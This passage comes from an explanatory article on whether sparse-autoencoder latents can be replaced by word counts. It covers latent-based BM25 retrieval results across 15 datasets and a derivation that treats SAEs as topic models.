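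Two of the four tasks include word-based baselines. For co-occurring concepts, one baseline is a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same texts. Its topics were less strongly associated with one another than the pairs of latents were. But the topic model had 100 topics, compared with about 61,500 labelled latents. Jiang and colleagues also selected the pairs of latents for their strong association, and they do not describe doing the same for the topics.

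The search task is a better test. It has six collections of 10,000 texts each, with 30 to 50 queries per collection for properties such as tone or a story's setting. In the word-based baseline, a language model turns the query into likely key phrases, and a standard word search looks for them. Latents generally matched or beat this and every other baseline. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", latents found a text that repeats a French phrase over and over, while ordinary embeddings found one about loops. Key phrases can't help much with such a query, because the repeated words could be anything. However, a language model judged relevance, and settings such as the number of key phrases were chosen to score best on these same queries.

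### Latents in a search formula for words

The most even contest between latents and words uses BM25, a formula that search engines have relied on since the 1990s. A document's score $s$ is the sum of the contributions of all terms $t$ in the query:

$$s = \sum_t w_t\, \frac{(k+1)\, f_t}{f_t + kL}, \qquad w_t = \ln\!\left(\frac{N+1}{n_t + 0.5} - 1\right)$$

$f_t$ is the number of times the term occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents, and $n_t$ is the number of documents that contain the term. The left-hand fraction grows with $f_t$ but levels off, and the constant $k$ sets how quickly. $L$ is larger for longer documents, so that they don't score higher just because they are long. The factor $w_t$, called the inverse document frequency (IDF), gives rare terms more weight. Among a million documents, a term that occurs in half has an IDF of 0, and a term that occurs in 1,000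 has an IDF of 6.9.

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) use latents instead of words in this formula. They train SAEs on the single-token activations of retrievers, which are language models trained to match queries with documents. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 16 fire per token. They sum each latent's values over the text and replace $f_t$ with the square root of that sum. They also multiply each latent's contribution by its value in the query. The SAEs are trained on general web text, not on the test documents.

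The test covers 15 search datasets. The scores below are averages of nDCG@10, which is 1 if the most relevant documents come first among the top ten results and 0 if none of the ten is relevant:

| Source of the terms | Retriever's own scoring | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the text | – | 0.419 |
| Latents from BERT, not trained for search | – | 0.245 |
| Latents from Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
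| Latents from Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| Latents from GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

Latents from each of the three retrievers beat word counts on 14 of the 15 datasets. Clavié and colleagues used the same documents and formula for latents and words, and tuned the formula's constants for both. This is strong evidence against the claim that word counts can replace latents in search, at least when words are counted in the usual way.

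Latents do not always outperform word counts. In the table's BERT row, latents from this ordinary language model did worse than word counts on all 15 datasets. The other latents' advantage therefore seems to come from the retrievers' training on queries and documents, which the word counts did not have. A retriever learns from examples that a page about purchasing a house satisfies someone who searches for "buy a house".

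Words also outperform latents from the best retrievers on some datasets. On the Touché dataset, words scored 0.667 and the best latents 0.405. On LIMIT, a test that is easy for exact word matching, words found 95 percent of the relevant documents within the top 20 results, compared with 83 percent for latents from GTE-ModernColBERT and 51 percent for those from Contriever. Latents can lose the exact wording, so words and latents can't replace each other without loss.

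### A vocabulary of what?

Clavié and colleagues explain why a formula for words also works on latents. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the word at rank $r$ occurs about $1/r$ times as often as the most common word. If the top word occurs a million times, the thousandth occurs about 1,000 times. IDF depends on these differences, because it would give every term the same weight if all were equally common.

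Latents from the Nomic retriever are distributed similarly to words across a large collection of web passages. A few fire in very many texts, just as "the" appears in very many texts, and most are rare. However, the most common latents are even more dominant than the most common words, and frequency falls less steeply among the rest.

This resemblance concerns only how often the units occur. City populations also roughly follow Zipf's law, so following it doesn't show that the units are words. Suppose someone replaces every word in a collection with a code for its meaning, so that "buy" and "purchase" get the same code. A few codes would still be very common and most would be rare, and BM25 would still work. But the codes would not be a vocabulary of surface words, because no single word count would match them.

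Some latents do behave like such codes. One fires on "buy", "bought" and "purchase", and another on "footballer" and "striker". Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort all the latents into three groups. About a third are lexical, such as one that fires on "bridge" in any context. About 10 percent cover synonyms or close variants of one idea, and most cover a broad subject, such as archaeology. The researchers reviewed 500 of these labels and agreed with every one, although agreeing with a label is easier than assigning it independently.

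A word count could probably replace many of the lexical latents, and a short word list could probably replace most of the latents for synonyms. A latent for archaeology would need a long list, and the examples don't show whether even that would work. The latent may fire on "park" in "archaeological park" but not in "car park". To find out, an analyst would have to measure the list's precision at the token level.

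### Word lists for topics

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, connect latents to word counts in another way. They start from latent Dirichlet allocation, a classic topic model that treats each text as a mixture of topics, with shares $\theta_k$ that add up to 1. The model generates each word by drawing a topic according to these shares and then drawing a word from that topic's distribution. A text that is 75 percent football and 25 percent finance should contain many words like "goal" and some like "loan".

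Girrbach and Akata apply this idea to embeddings of whole texts. In their version, each step adds a small vector in the direction of a topic instead of a word. They assume that there are very many such steps, that all vectors for one topic point the same way, and that topics contribute independently. The embedding is then $D = Wa$ plus random noise, where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions and $a_k$ is the total strength of topic $k$. With suitable assumptions about which strengths are likely, finding the most probable $a$ for a given embedding means minimizing

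$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1, \qquad a \ge 0$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is the standard SAE loss, apart from a constant factor and the offset. Under these assumptions, the latents are topics and their values are the topic strengths.

The derivation doesn't involve words. If an embedding were a weighted sum of word counts, as in the transformer without layers, each topic direction would be a mixture of word vectors, and the model would reduce to the classic one. Real embedding models also use word order and context, so the result doesn't imply that latents are word lists.

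The word lists come from a separate step, after the SAE has finished training. For each latent $k$, a second model learns a distribution $B_k$ over 5,000 common words so that the active latents predict the words in each text:

$$P(w) = 0.3\, P_0(w) + 0.7 \sum_k \theta_k\, B_k(w)$$

$P_0$ is the word's general frequency, and $\theta_k$ is the latent's share of the total activation. If "goal" has a probability of 0.04 under a football latent with a share of 0.75, a probability of zero under the other latents, and a general frequency of 0.001, the formula predicts that "goal" makes up about 2.1 percent of the text's words.

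These distributions describe which words appear in texts where a latent is active, so they have the same weakness as text-level correlations. They also can't show what is lost when counts replace latents, because the formula still includes the latents.

Girrbach and Akata compare their topics with those of eight other topic models, six of which use only word counts. They gave a language model five of a topic's top 20 words and one word from another topic, and it had to pick out the word that didn't belong. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54.3 percent of the time for the SAE topics and 44.6 percent for the best alternative, which used word counts. Guessing would give 16.7 percent. This test measures how well the words in a list fit together, not whether the topics predict anything, so it doesn't show whether word counts can replace latents. Their method also merges latents whose words have similar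 meanings, which may make the lists more coherent.

The same procedure works for images. Girrbach and Akata trained SAEs on image embeddings and fitted the word distributions to captions written by another model. These latents got coherent word lists too, so a word list can describe a latent well even when there are no words for the latent to detect. Some lists filled up with common words that explain little, and Girrbach and Akata suspect that the latents behind them represent things that are hard to put into words.
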